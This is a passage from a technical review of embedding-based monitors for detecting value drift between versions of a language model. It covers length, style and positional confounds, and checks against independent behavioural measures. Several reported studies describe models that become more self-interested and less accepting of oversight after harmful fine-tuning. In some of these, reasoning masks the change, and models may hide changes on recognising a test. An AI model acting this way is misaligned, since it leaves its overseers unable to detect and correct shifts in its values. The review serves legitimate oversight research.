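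*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 embedding models on five search collections. By an overall measure, most pairs of models arranged the texts similarly. But when two models each picked the ten texts closest to a query, they usually had fewer than seven in common. Agreement tended to be highest between models from the same family. This suggests that if a monitor ranks questions by distance and sends the top ten to a human reader, the choice of embedding model could affect which answers that person sees.

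Embedding models agree more on the distances between texts that are close together. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between the same pairs of texts under different embedding models. In a collection of arguments, the correlation between two models' distances was above 0.8 for pairs with a cosine distance of up to about 0.16, and it fell to nearly zero for distant pairs. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that two models trained in the usual way preserve short distances up to a constant factor. This helps with monitoring, because old and new answers to the same question are usually close, but a threshold would still need to be converted by that factor when switching models.

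Several studies compare embedding models directly as drift detectors, but for changes in the texts that people send to a system.

- *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data.* *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) changed the proportions of two classes of text in samples of 5,000. Four embedding models performed comparably, although Sentence-BERT and larger networks tended to detect the change sooner.
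- *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text.* Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, found that embeddings from large language models were more sensitive to drift than older kinds.
- *DetAIL.* *DetAIL* (2022) cites a comparison in which drift detectors worked better with shorter vectors.

These findings concern sensitivity, but a value monitor also needs to avoid false alarms. An embedding model that responds strongly to every change would detect drift quickly but raise many false alarms. For politically loaded words, newer embeddings may not be more sensitive. Hoeken, Alacam and colleagues compared how Dutch and English communities with different politics use such words in *Methodological Insights in Detecting Subtle Semantic Shifts*. Older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, could detect differences in connotation, unlike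 methods based on distance between context-dependent vectors.

A developer can run the monitor with two embedding models from different families and read the answers wherever their results differ. In the healthcare test by Rauba and colleagues, a second embedding model would have shown that the result depended on the choice of model. Matching results are harder to interpret, because both models can get the stance wrong, as most embedding models did in Cao's example about polar bears.

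### When the embedding model itself changes

A monitor may run for years, and the provider may update or withdraw the embedding model in that time. The stored baseline vectors then come from one model and the new vectors from another. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, the distance calculation fails and the developer notices. If the lengths match, the program still returns a distance, but it reflects both the change in the answers and the change in the embedding model.

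In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated how an update to the embedding model affects safety classifiers, which are programs that flag toxic text from its embedding. They trained classifiers on two Qwen language models' embeddings of online comments, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate the update. Without noise, a classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one about 85 percent of the time. With noise of size 0.02, this fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring only confidence could have missed the failure.

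The noise was much larger than the paper states. The paper says that noise of size 0.02 turns a vector by about 1 degree, but its formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, which turns the vector by about 31 degrees. The paper also warns that real updates may behave differently from its simulation. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail without warning after a large change in the embeddings, but not that ordinary updates cause such large changes.

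In a distance monitor, the same change would cause false alarms instead. A turn of 31 degrees would produce a cosine distance of 0.14 even if the old and new answers were identical. In the idealised embedding used earlier, a complete reversal of stance adds only 0.08.

The simplest protection against changes in the embedding model is to freeze it by downloading one with public weights and keeping the same copy. The method for combining word vectors into a text vector must stay the same too, because Nastase and Merlo found that two methods can produce text vectors almost at right angles to each other. As a frozen model ages, it may represent new names and events poorly.

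A developer who uses a commercial embedding service cannot prevent updates but can detect them, for example by embedding a few fixed texts at every check and comparing the results with the vectors stored for those texts. The distance should be zero, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the distance is larger than that, the embedding service has changed, whether or not the monitored model has.

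After switching to a new embedding model, the developer needs to embed the stored answers again with it. This puts old and new answers in the same space, so the distance between them no longer includes the effect of changing the embedding model. It requires the original texts, because a stored vector or centroid can't be recalculated without them. The developer also needs to recalculate the baseline similarity, the null distance and the threshold.

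When a developer switches embedding models, distances from earlier checks remain on the old scale. If the distance was 0.04 last month and is 0.07 after the switch, the increase may come entirely from the new embedding model. To make the old and new distances comparable, the developer has to re-embed the answers from every earlier version with the new model and recompute all the distances.

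## Tests in which only length, tone or formatting changes

Even with a frozen embedding model, the distance between outputs can rise because the new model version writes shorter answers, adds a disclaimer or adopts a friendlier tone. To measure how much distance such changes produce, an experimenter has to change a text's form without changing the position it takes. Length is the easiest feature to test, because anyone can truncate a text.

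### The same texts at different lengths

An earlier study by Fengming Liu compared Reddit comments by conservatives and liberals from 2019 to 2025. After December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, the mean cosine similarity among conservatives' comments was 0.0081 higher than expected from the previous trend. Liberals' comments changed far less. AI tools seemed to have made conservatives write more alike.

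Liu and Shu re-examined that result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the mean similarity between comments at each length. Under DeBERTa, the mean rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the break in the earlier study. Under BGE, which is trained for similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so such training doesn't by itself prevent length effects. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. The vectors of longer comments lay closer to the direction that all the vectors share, which is the source of anisotropy.

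The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Similarity under DeBERTa fell along with length and levelled off when length did. A forecast that extended the early decline made the later, flat similarity scores look like a rise.

Liu and Shu tested how much of the result could come from length alone by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, from any year and either camp. Only the distribution of lengths stayed the same. Over fifty repetitions, the scrambled data still gave 81 percent of the difference between the camps (0.0072 of 0.0089).

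The replacements were real comments, though, and people may write short comments about different things than long ones. A simulation avoided this problem by drawing all its texts from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cutting them to the lengths observed in each month. It reproduced 78 percent of the difference under DeBERTa and 96 percent under BGE. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the real difference was much smaller (0.0031), and the simulation reproduced all of it.

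The same error appeared on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where texts had become longer instead of shorter. Liu and Shu embedded 575,000 answers from eight of its sites. On Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity under DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT appeared. Random answers of the same length gave jumps of 1.9 and 2.1, even though the average answer grew only from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The direction of the effect also depended on the embedding model. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell as length increased up to about 40 words, and under BGE it hardly changed on these answers.

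Liu and Shu then rated 31 studies that use embeddings to measure how similar texts are. They judged 6 of the 12 studies that compare time periods to be at medium or higher risk of this error, compared with 4 of the other 19. As far as they could verify, none of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for text length. The ratings don't show that any study's result is wrong. A drift monitor also compares time periods, so it belongs to the higher-risk group.

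### From groups of texts to pairs of answers

Liu and Shu measured similarity within groups of texts, whereas a monitor compares old and new answers to the same question. A rough calculation, which extends the previous section's formula for a component that all texts share, shows what their figures could mean for such pairs. If that component takes up a share a₁ of one vector's squared length and a₂ of the other's, and the remaining parts have similarity s, then

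cos(u, v) = √(a₁a₂) + √((1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)) · s

The BGE figures suggest a share of 0.452 at 10 words and 0.612 at 150 words. The table sets s to 0.8 for every pair, so all pairs differ equally in content.

| Old answer | New answer | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 150 words | 0.078 |
| 150 words | 10 words | 0.105 |
| 10 words | 10 words | 0.110 |
| 10 words | 150 words | 0.105 |

When a model's answers shrink from 150 words to 10, the distance rises from 0.078 to 0.105, so shorter answers can look like drift. When answers grow longer, the distance falls slightly, which can hide a small drift. Small drifts are even easier to miss when both versions write long answers, because the same difference in content then produces a distance of 0.078 instead of 0.110.

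A longer answer usually contains new wording as well, and together these can shift an embedding more than a factual error does. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) built 83,263 sets of three texts: an original passage, a near-copy with one wrong fact, and a longer, wordier rewrite by a language model instructed to keep every fact. On the 8,327 sets held back for testing, the small embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M gave the near-copies an average similarity to the originals of 0.992 and the faithful rewrites 0.827, which puts the rewrites more than twenty times as far away. The gap between the two similarities was 0.12 for the quarter of rewrites with the least expansion and 0.22 for the quarter with the most.

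This is an extreme test, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. No person checked whether the rewrites kept every fact. The passages came from encyclopedias, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises, not chatbot answers. Still, the test shows that padding an answer can move its embedding much further than changing what it asserts.

Length mattered much less in a study of real model answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with 24 other measures of likeness on 500 pairs of answers to the same open-ended prompts. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, embedding similarity correlated at 0.08 with similarity in length, 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists, −0.02 with similarity in the use of headers, and about 0.64 with measures of shared wording and matching sentences. Two other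 recent embedding models gave similar results.

These figures favour recent embedding models, but they come from pairs of answers that also differed in content. A feature such as length can explain little of the variation among such pairs and still account for most of the distance after an update that changes nothing else. Small effects also matter because even replacing the model adds little distance. In a larger sample from 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between two answers by the same model to the same prompt and 0.18 between answers by different models, a difference of about 0.08.

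### Changes of topic within an answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that long texts get similar embeddings mainly because they cover more subjects, so length itself may not be the cause. They lengthened each sentence from a set of scientific abstracts by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the collection. With the embedding model bge-large, ten repetitions reduced the average distance between texts only a little. Adding the following sentences reduced it more, and adding nine random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repetition.

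Their explanation uses the same simplification as the earlier calculation for ten-sentence answers, that a text's embedding is the average of its k sentence embeddings. If those have length 1 and an average cosine distance of D from one another, the average distance from the text's embedding to its own sentences is

1 − √(1 − (k − 1)D / k)

For ten sentences, this is about 0.05 when D = 0.1 and 0.2 when D = 0.4, so the embedding of a varied text is not close to most of what the text contains. Gao and colleagues tested the relationship on texts that bge-large had embedded whole and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two quantities.

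An answer about assisted dying that covers suffering, law, religion and medical practice will have an embedding that represents none of them closely. If an update makes a model cover more viewpoints, the embeddings of its answers may drift towards a general average for the topic, whatever verdict each answer reaches. Embedding-based search has a related problem. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found in paired tests that such search gave a higher score to a single sentence containing the evidence than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its document.

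The two explanations are compatible. Cutting a Reddit comment from 150 words to 10 removes topics as well as words, so the truncation test can't separate the two effects, and repetition alone did cause some crowding. Matching answers by word count may therefore not be enough for a monitor, because two 200-word answers can still differ in how many topics they cover.

### Openings and endings

Many embedding models give the beginning of a text extra weight. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless filler at different points in essays, reviews, posts and scientific papers, and compared the embeddings before and after. The size of the effect varied with how an embedding model represents word order. The table gives the average similarity to the original when filler made up 20 percent of the text.

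| How the model represents word order | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the word vectors (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty for distance between words (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences in texts to test whether openings get more weight in an embedding only because writers often put their main point first. Whichever sentence came first still tended to get more weight. They suspect this is because training usually cuts overlong texts at the end, so models are trained on more beginnings than endings.

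Other tests also found that embeddings favor the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) embedded parts of texts separately with text-embedding-3-large, Promptfoo's default. On one dataset, the beginning had a similarity of 0.87 to the full text and the end 0.73. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) joined several Wikipedia articles in every possible order and found that the document's embedding represented the first article best. These documents were far longer than a typical chatbot answer. In one of the two embedding models tested, the special token that supplies the document's vector put the most attention weight on the early words, and spreading that weight evenly reduced the bias. *LMK > CLS* (2026) found that training on longer texts also reduces the bias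 in models of this type but doesn't remove it.

Some newer embedding models have the opposite bias. They take the text's vector from its last token, and *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that this vector depends heavily on the final words. Adeola's experiment used a model of this type.

Suppose an update adds "I don't hold personal views, but here are some perspectives" to the start of every answer about abortion. If the embedding model gives more weight to the start of a text, this could shift the embedding of every answer, while a reversed verdict in the last sentence would have little effect. A model that gives more weight to the end would be more sensitive to the verdict, but also to a closing offer of further help. Refusals usually begin with the refusal, so a model that favours openings should make a switch from helping to refusing easy to detect, but a new greeting could cause a similar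 alarm.

Of the 25 features that Qiu and colleagues measured, stock openings and closings separated models most sharply. For openings, the average difference was 0.32 between models and 0.07 within a single model. A monitor can remove greetings and closing offers before embedding, but it should count disclaimers separately, because a model that starts to disclaim any opinion on abortion may have changed in what it is willing to say.

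### Tone and formatting

Rewriting a text in another tone can produce a large distance. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite short paragraphs in 16 directions, such as more or less formal, more or less sarcastic, and in the active or passive voice. When Adeola embedded the results, different versions of the same paragraph had an average similarity of 0.79, or a distance of 0.21. Some rewrites probably changed the content too, since one direction turned a paragraph into an attempt to persuade.

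Plain rephrasing has a smaller effect. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that documents rephrased by a language model had an average similarity above 0.93 to the originals under OpenAI's ada-002, while random pairs were typically below 0.75. On the relative scale from the previous section, rephrasing moved a document, on average, up to 28 percent as far as replacing it with an unrelated one.

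Poor rewriting doesn't explain most of the embedding movement in these tests. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) asked people to rate rewrites for how well they made the intended change and kept the meaning. Conversions between formal and informal language averaged 3.95 out of 5. For most kinds of rewrite, the rating correlated only weakly with how far the embedding moved (about −0.2), and embeddings moved substantially even when people considered the rewrite faithful. Across 16 embedding models, robustness to style and robustness to length were partly separate, and larger models were not generally more robust. A good score on an ordinary benchmark therefore doesn't show that an embedding model is robust to changes in tone.

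Two studies of French literature varied the style but kept the subject fixed. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) used retellings of one anecdote, after Raymond Queneau, and found that the spread of the embeddings correlated at 0.36 with measures of vocabulary and at −0.12 with punctuation. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) had three language models retell a bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Traces of the styles remained in the embeddings produced by thirteen embedding models. That study reduced the vectors to two dimensions before measuring their spread, so its results can't be converted into cosine distances.

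In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, a language model reduced 6,000 research grant abstracts to key points and expanded them again. The average distance from an abstract to the previous year's grants barely changed under SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific papers. However, a text's embedding can move without changing its average distance to a large collection, so the original and the rewrite may still have been some distance apart.

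None of these experiments used model answers about values, and none isolated hedging, bullet points or markdown while keeping the content fixed. Hedging may be impossible to isolate completely, because it also weakens the stance. A developer could test much of the rest with about a hundred stored answers. A language model would rewrite each answer once as bullet points, once in a formal tone and once at half the length, and a person would check that the stance had not changed. The developer would then compare the distance between each answer and its rewrites with the distance between that answer and one that argues the opposite side. This would show whether the embedding model is suitable for detecting value drift.

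A shared style can also hide a real difference. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity between these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8 and would have passed the test in Promptfoo's example. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of this similarity to the shared prompt and a house style that models share.

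### Comparing answers of equal length

The simplest correction is to compare only texts of similar length. Liu and Shu divided the comments into five groups by word count, computed the similarity within each group and averaged the results. With DeBERTa, this reduced the difference between the political camps from 4.0 standard deviations to 1.1, which was no longer significant. A monitor with many answers per question could compare each new answer only with old answers whose word count is within, say, 20 percent of its own.

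Cutting all answers to the same length is easier. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers by language models with answers by people, which were about a quarter as long. It found that one model's answers resemble each other more than different people's answers do, even when the length of the models' answers is capped. But cutting answers to moral dilemmas can remove the verdict, which often comes at the end.

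Matching by length can also remove the change that matters most. Refusals are often short, so if a new version refuses a request that the old one answered in 300 words, there may be no old answer of similar length to compare with the refusal. The monitor should report unmatched answers instead of dropping them.

### A length placebo for a monitor

The placebo by Liu and Shu needs some changes before a monitor can use it. Swapping in random texts about other subjects works for similarity within a group, but in a comparison of paired answers the change of subject would dominate the distance. The replacements have to answer the same question:

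1. Collect many baseline answers to each question at a wide range of lengths, asking the old version for short or long answers if necessary.
2. For each new answer, draw a random answer of about the same length from this pool.
3. Measure the distance between the stored baseline answers and these replacements, using the same method as for the new answers.
4. Repeat the draw about fifty times and average the results.

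Suppose the null distance is 0.06, the distance to the new answers is 0.10 and the distance to the replacements is 0.09. Length then accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 increase, and the remaining 0.01 could come from tone, knowledge or values. No one has tested this version. One weakness is that a model asked for a short answer may leave out different points from a model that writes short answers by default.

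### Subtracting the average vector

Another common correction, called centering, removes the component that all texts share. The monitor averages all the embeddings, subtracts this average from each one and rescales the results to unit length. Centering reduces anisotropy, but it doesn't remove length effects. After centering, the similarity of the truncated Reddit comments under DeBERTa was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150.

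Centering can reverse a true effect. Liu and Shu applied it to stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who saw an idea from an AI produced more similar stories than writers who didn't. Under all three embedding models, the AI-assisted stories were more alike in the raw embeddings but less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations, after centering and rescaling.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Two similar texts lie 10 degrees on either side of a common direction, and two less similar texts lie 30 degrees on either side of it. The distances within the pairs are 0.06 and 0.50. Subtracting the average of the similar pair from all four vectors turns that pair into two short vectors pointing in opposite directions, and rescaling stretches them to full length. The distance within this pair becomes 2.00, and the distance within the other becomes 1.89,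 so the more similar pair now appears less similar.

Rescaling causes the reversal, so omitting that step prevents it. The excess distance defined earlier, ½‖m_old − m_new‖², does not have this problem because subtracting the same vector from both averages leaves their difference unchanged.

### Rewriting answers into a common format

Removing style from an embedding has proved difficult. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) trained a network to split embeddings of headlines into a content part and a style part, but the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. When the network combined one headline's content with another's style, a headline about plentiful lettuce in Western Australia became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians". *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of writing scores, found that style measures and content embeddings contain much of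 the same information, so a statistical correction for style would also remove some content.

Adeola retrained the embedding model to ignore style, which raised the average similarity between versions of the same paragraph from 0.79 to 0.96. In 71 percent of sets, the retrained model still placed the near-copy with a wrong fact closer to the original than the faithful rewrite. It also gave low scores to accurate summaries because they left things out.

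A monitor can instead standardise the text before embedding it, much as the grant study did. A separate language model rewrites each answer in a fixed form, such as one sentence for the verdict and one for each reason, in plain words and a set order. The same model has to process old and new answers with the same instructions, and its input must not reveal which version wrote them. Standardising should remove most of the variation in phrasing, so the developer then measures the null distance again on the standardised answers.

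The rewriting model may drop a qualification or soften an unusual view, so someone has to check a sample against the original answers. Standardising can also turn a reversed answer into a near-copy of the old one, with "should" changed to "should not", which is the type of change embeddings detect worst. As with the fixed options for dilemmas, the monitor can compare the verdicts directly and embed only the reasons. But a language model then has to read every answer, which removes most of the method's cost advantage over a judge model.

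## Comparisons with independent measures of behaviour

No published study appears to have tested directly whether embedding distance tracks values. To do so, a researcher would collect answers from several versions of a model, compute the distances between them, and have people or a judge model score the same answers for the values they express. The researcher would then check whether the distances correlate with differences in the scores. The closest studies either compare a distance with something else about the model, such as whether the programs it writes still work, or score its values carefully but compute no embeddings.

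### Explanations that moved while the code did not

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used both sentence embeddings of model answers and a separate check on what the models did. They gave language models 50 programming problems, edited the problem statements step by step, and ran the resulting programs against tests written for the original problems. In one series of edits, they replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one and then swapped ordinary words for obscure technical ones, so that a task about "characters" became one about "phonemes". For three reasoning models, they also embedded the explanation behind each program with Sentence-BERT and measured its cosine distance from the explanation for the unedited problem.

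Renaming the function alone produced a median distance of about 0.24. After ten word swaps, a quarter of the explanations had moved by about 0.35 or more. Yet more than half of the explanations that moved by at least 0.30 came with code that still passed the original tests.

That figure alone doesn't show that the distance was uninformative, because a large distance would still have been a warning sign if nearly all the other programs had passed. The best available comparison is the overall pass rate for this series of edits, which was 46 percent, with reasoning models about 4 points higher than the rest. A program with a much-changed explanation was therefore about as likely to pass as any other.

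Passing the tests was not always the right outcome. As Ismailov and Asanova point out, if a swapped word changed the task, code that still passed shows that the model ignored the change. Reusing the program was correct when the new word made no practical difference. In both cases, the code behaved as before although the explanation changed.

Some of the movement was probably due to chance. The models answered each prompt only once, at a setting that allows random variation, and the study does not report the distance between two explanations of the same unedited problem. That distance could account for much of the 0.24.

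The study compared edited prompts rather than versions of a model, and it measured whether code worked, not a model's values. The closest parallel would be a model that reaches the same moral verdicts as before but explains them differently. A monitor that embeds whole answers would detect the new explanations. A programmer can ignore a new explanation if the code still works, but the monitor's user couldn't ignore new moral reasons, because they can themselves be a change in values.

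### Which answers got worse after an update

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that real updates to open models had turned correct answers into wrong ones. Such losses are common even when a model improves on average. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 8 points, but the new version gave wrong answers to 27 percent of the questions that the old one had answered correctly.

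One signal in the study resembles embedding distance but uses the models' own internal vectors. It is the cosine distance between the last-layer vectors that the two versions of a model produce for the same text. The vectors must have the same number of dimensions, which limited this part of the study to three updates.

If internal drift predicted errors, it would be larger for newly wrong answers than for answers that stayed right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drift at the end of the answer ranked a newly wrong answer above a still-correct one only 51 to 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On MMLU-Pro, it did so 56 to 71 percent of the time. The best result, 77 percent, came from averaging the vectors over every word of the answer for one update on GSM8K, but the same method gave 50 percent for another update on the same test. These figures overstate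 how well drift predicts errors, since they appear to count whichever direction worked better, larger drift or smaller, and so can't fall below 50 percent.

Sheng and Lu used a stricter test to check whether drift adds anything to the new version's own confidence in its answer. They fitted a predictor to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. Adding the drift at the end of the text improved the ranking in 6 of the 18 combinations of test and update, by at most 4 percentage points, and made it worse in the other 12. Adding the drift averaged over all the words produced one large gain, of 13.5 points, for the Qwen2 update on harder mathematics problems.

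No other signal worked everywhere either. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to each word of the same answer produced the most frequent gains. The best signal also changed from one update to the next, so a developer couldn't assume that a monitor tuned on the last update would work on the next.

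The table shows how often each of three signals ranked a newly wrong answer above the others on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, across the updates for which that signal was available.

| Signal | Only questions the old version got right | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between internal vectors | 56–71% | 53–62% |
| New version's confidence | 82–85% | 59–63% |
| Difference between the versions' probabilities for the answer options | 94–100% | 67–77% |

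If the old answer was right, any changed answer is wrong, so comparing the option probabilities finds the losses almost perfectly. On the full set, the comparison also flags the many answers that changed from wrong to right or from one mistake to another. Someone monitoring values faces the harder task in the last column and has no answer key, so even a measure that found every changed verdict would not show which changes were for the worse. The results do support giving the model fixed options in moral dilemmas, since the option probabilities tracked changed answers far better than the distance between vectors did.

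These findings apply only loosely to sentence embeddings. Two versions of a model are different networks, so the same coordinate may represent different things in each, even when their vectors have the same length. A frozen embedding model avoids this problem. The study also predicted errors of fact, reasoning and programming, and an update could change what the model favours without affecting any of these.

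### An index fitted to human labels

Human judgment can also serve as the independent measure. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and threshold of their Goal Drift Index to human labels. The index's semantic component averages a network's hidden states over the whole response, so it is closer to an internal vector than to the output of a trained embedding model.

The calibration used very little data. The paper gives the size of the calibration set as 6 tasks in one place and 18 in another. Even 18 tasks with three rounds of revision each give only 54 observations for fitting four weights and a threshold, and successive revisions of the same answer are not independent.

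Other figures in the paper also conflict. It reports that 27.5 percent of tasks converged, meaning further revision stopped changing the quality of the answer, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5 percent. The higher figure appears again later, while a caption states that 72.5 percent did not converge. The conflict doesn't affect the index directly, but it makes the paper's other results harder to rely on.

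The weights also leave the semantic component with little influence. Its weight of 0.38 is the largest of the four, but half the cosine distance can be at most 1, so this component can never reach the threshold of 0.44 by itself. In the idealised embedding used earlier, reversing the stance of an answer produces a distance of 0.08, which adds

0.38 × 0.08 / 2 ≈ 0.015

Changing a response's formatting can easily add more than reversing its stance. The structural component, which has a weight of 0.21, averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, each capped at 1. With five such features, doubling the length would add 0.21/5 ≈ 0.04, nearly three times as much as reversing the stance.

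The index probably did not measure values. The labels recorded drift in general, and honesty was the closest thing to a value in the tasks. Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of the rules they had set on the factual questions, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence, and none on the other tasks. The index averaged at most 0.034 higher on the factual questions than on programming and mathematics, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.12 within each type of task. Averages for the three types of task also can't show whether the index was higher for the answers that broke a rule.

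The model itself may not have changed. The paper refers to an "improved model" after each round, but it describes only a new prompt asking for a better answer, with no retraining. The index therefore tracked successive drafts of an answer. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low score would not rule out bad values, since the first draft could already reflect them.

### A measure tested on known changes

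The Kaplan study is a good model of how to validate a drift measure, although it did not use sentence embeddings. A separate language model sorted each answer into a category. On self-interest, for example, the categories were seeking extra resources or access, declining them, and hedging. The measure was the share of answers in the aligned category, which for self-interest was declining.

In the null test on self-interest, the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The hardware was a less expected source of variation. The same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different server instances, so a developer who measures a null distance on one server may underestimate the variation in a comparison across two servers.

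The harmful medical training described earlier produced drift of known strength. Every copy of a model received the same amount of training on the same 6,000 questions, and only the share of harmful answers differed. Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training in general. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell by 19 percentage points when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful and by 31 when all were.

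Training the control copies on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning switched off. Because training that looks harmless can change a model's values, a developer who wants to show that an embedding monitor is not triggered by harmless training would have to score the control model too.

In the preliminary run, fully harmful training lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from an 8-point fall to a 2-point rise. The share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of human oversight, although the second result was borderline. Selecting the dimensions that changed most tends to exaggerate the change, so Kaplan repeated the test with new questions for both, and the fall on self-interest was then 12 points. A developer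 who finds an unusually large embedding distance on one topic after an update should likewise check it with new questions.

### When reasoning hides the change

Reasoning hid most of the effect of harmful training on Qwen3.5-9B's answers. The table shows the size of the change with reasoning on and off, along with a measurement of the model's internal vectors. To get this measurement, Kaplan used published code to find a direction that separates power-seeking responses from other responses, then calculated how far training had moved the model along it.

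| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At 75 percent harmful, the answers with reasoning on scored within about 3 points of the control copy's. A second scorer, which graded each answer from 1 to 7, also found no difference.

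If two versions of a model give equally aligned answers under the tested settings, no measure that uses only those answers can recover a difference in values, whether it is a judge model, a toxicity rating or an embedding. Differences in wording could still raise the embedding distance, but nothing in the text would link the rise to self-interest. The hidden change matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and the model's answers would then change.

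A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the fall at 75 percent harmful was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when the model could write 256 tokens, or a few sentences, before answering. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so it wasn't a cover for bad intentions. Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Finally, reasoning raised even the control copy to 97 percent aligned, which left little room for differences to show.

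A monitor can detect some of the hidden change by collecting a second set of answers with reasoning off, where the service allows it, and by avoiding questions that nearly every version answers the same way. Neither step would reveal a change that a model conceals because it recognises the test. The judge models in the study rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, although answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others.

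Reading internal vectors isn't a complete solution either. Training a control copy of Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading, yet its answers became no more self-interested. Training on harmful answers instead caused a further shift about half as large. The readings responded to training of any kind, much as embedding distance responds to rewording of any kind, so they were informative about harm only when compared with a matched control.

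### Scoring the behaviour itself

Richter and colleagues score a chosen behaviour first, so they do not have to interpret a distance between texts. Their sequential test, described earlier, uses toxicity ratings, not sentence embeddings or internal vectors.

The researchers set the test's tolerance using differences with known causes. Changing only the sampling settings of a Llama 3 model gave a difference of 0.0038 on their scale, and a version trained to refuse less gave 0.076. They then trained five copies on ordinary sets of tasks, including mathematics and translation. At the strict tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected a change in toxicity in all five. One copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less. An embedding monitor might well have flagged these copies too, since such training changes how a model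 writes, but it wouldn't have shown that the answers had become more toxic.

The same test works for other scores. For translation quality, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test then detected a switch to a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after about 100 samples.

The main drawback is still having to choose a behaviour in advance, and some behaviours are hard to score. Richter and colleagues consider scoring deception an open problem. They also say the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a response to a hidden trigger.

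A judge model's scores can also drift if its provider updates the model. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel when the same judge rates both versions, except for changes that fall entirely within its blind spots. This argument holds only if the judge stays the same between the two ratings. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a check in which people score a fixed set of items before monitoring begins. The judge then rescores one of these items at regular intervals, mixed in with the new answers. The items and their human scores never change, so any shift in the judge's ratings of them, beyond chance, must come from the judge. Embedding a few fixed texts at every check can reveal changes in an embedding service in the same way.

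### The comparison nobody has made

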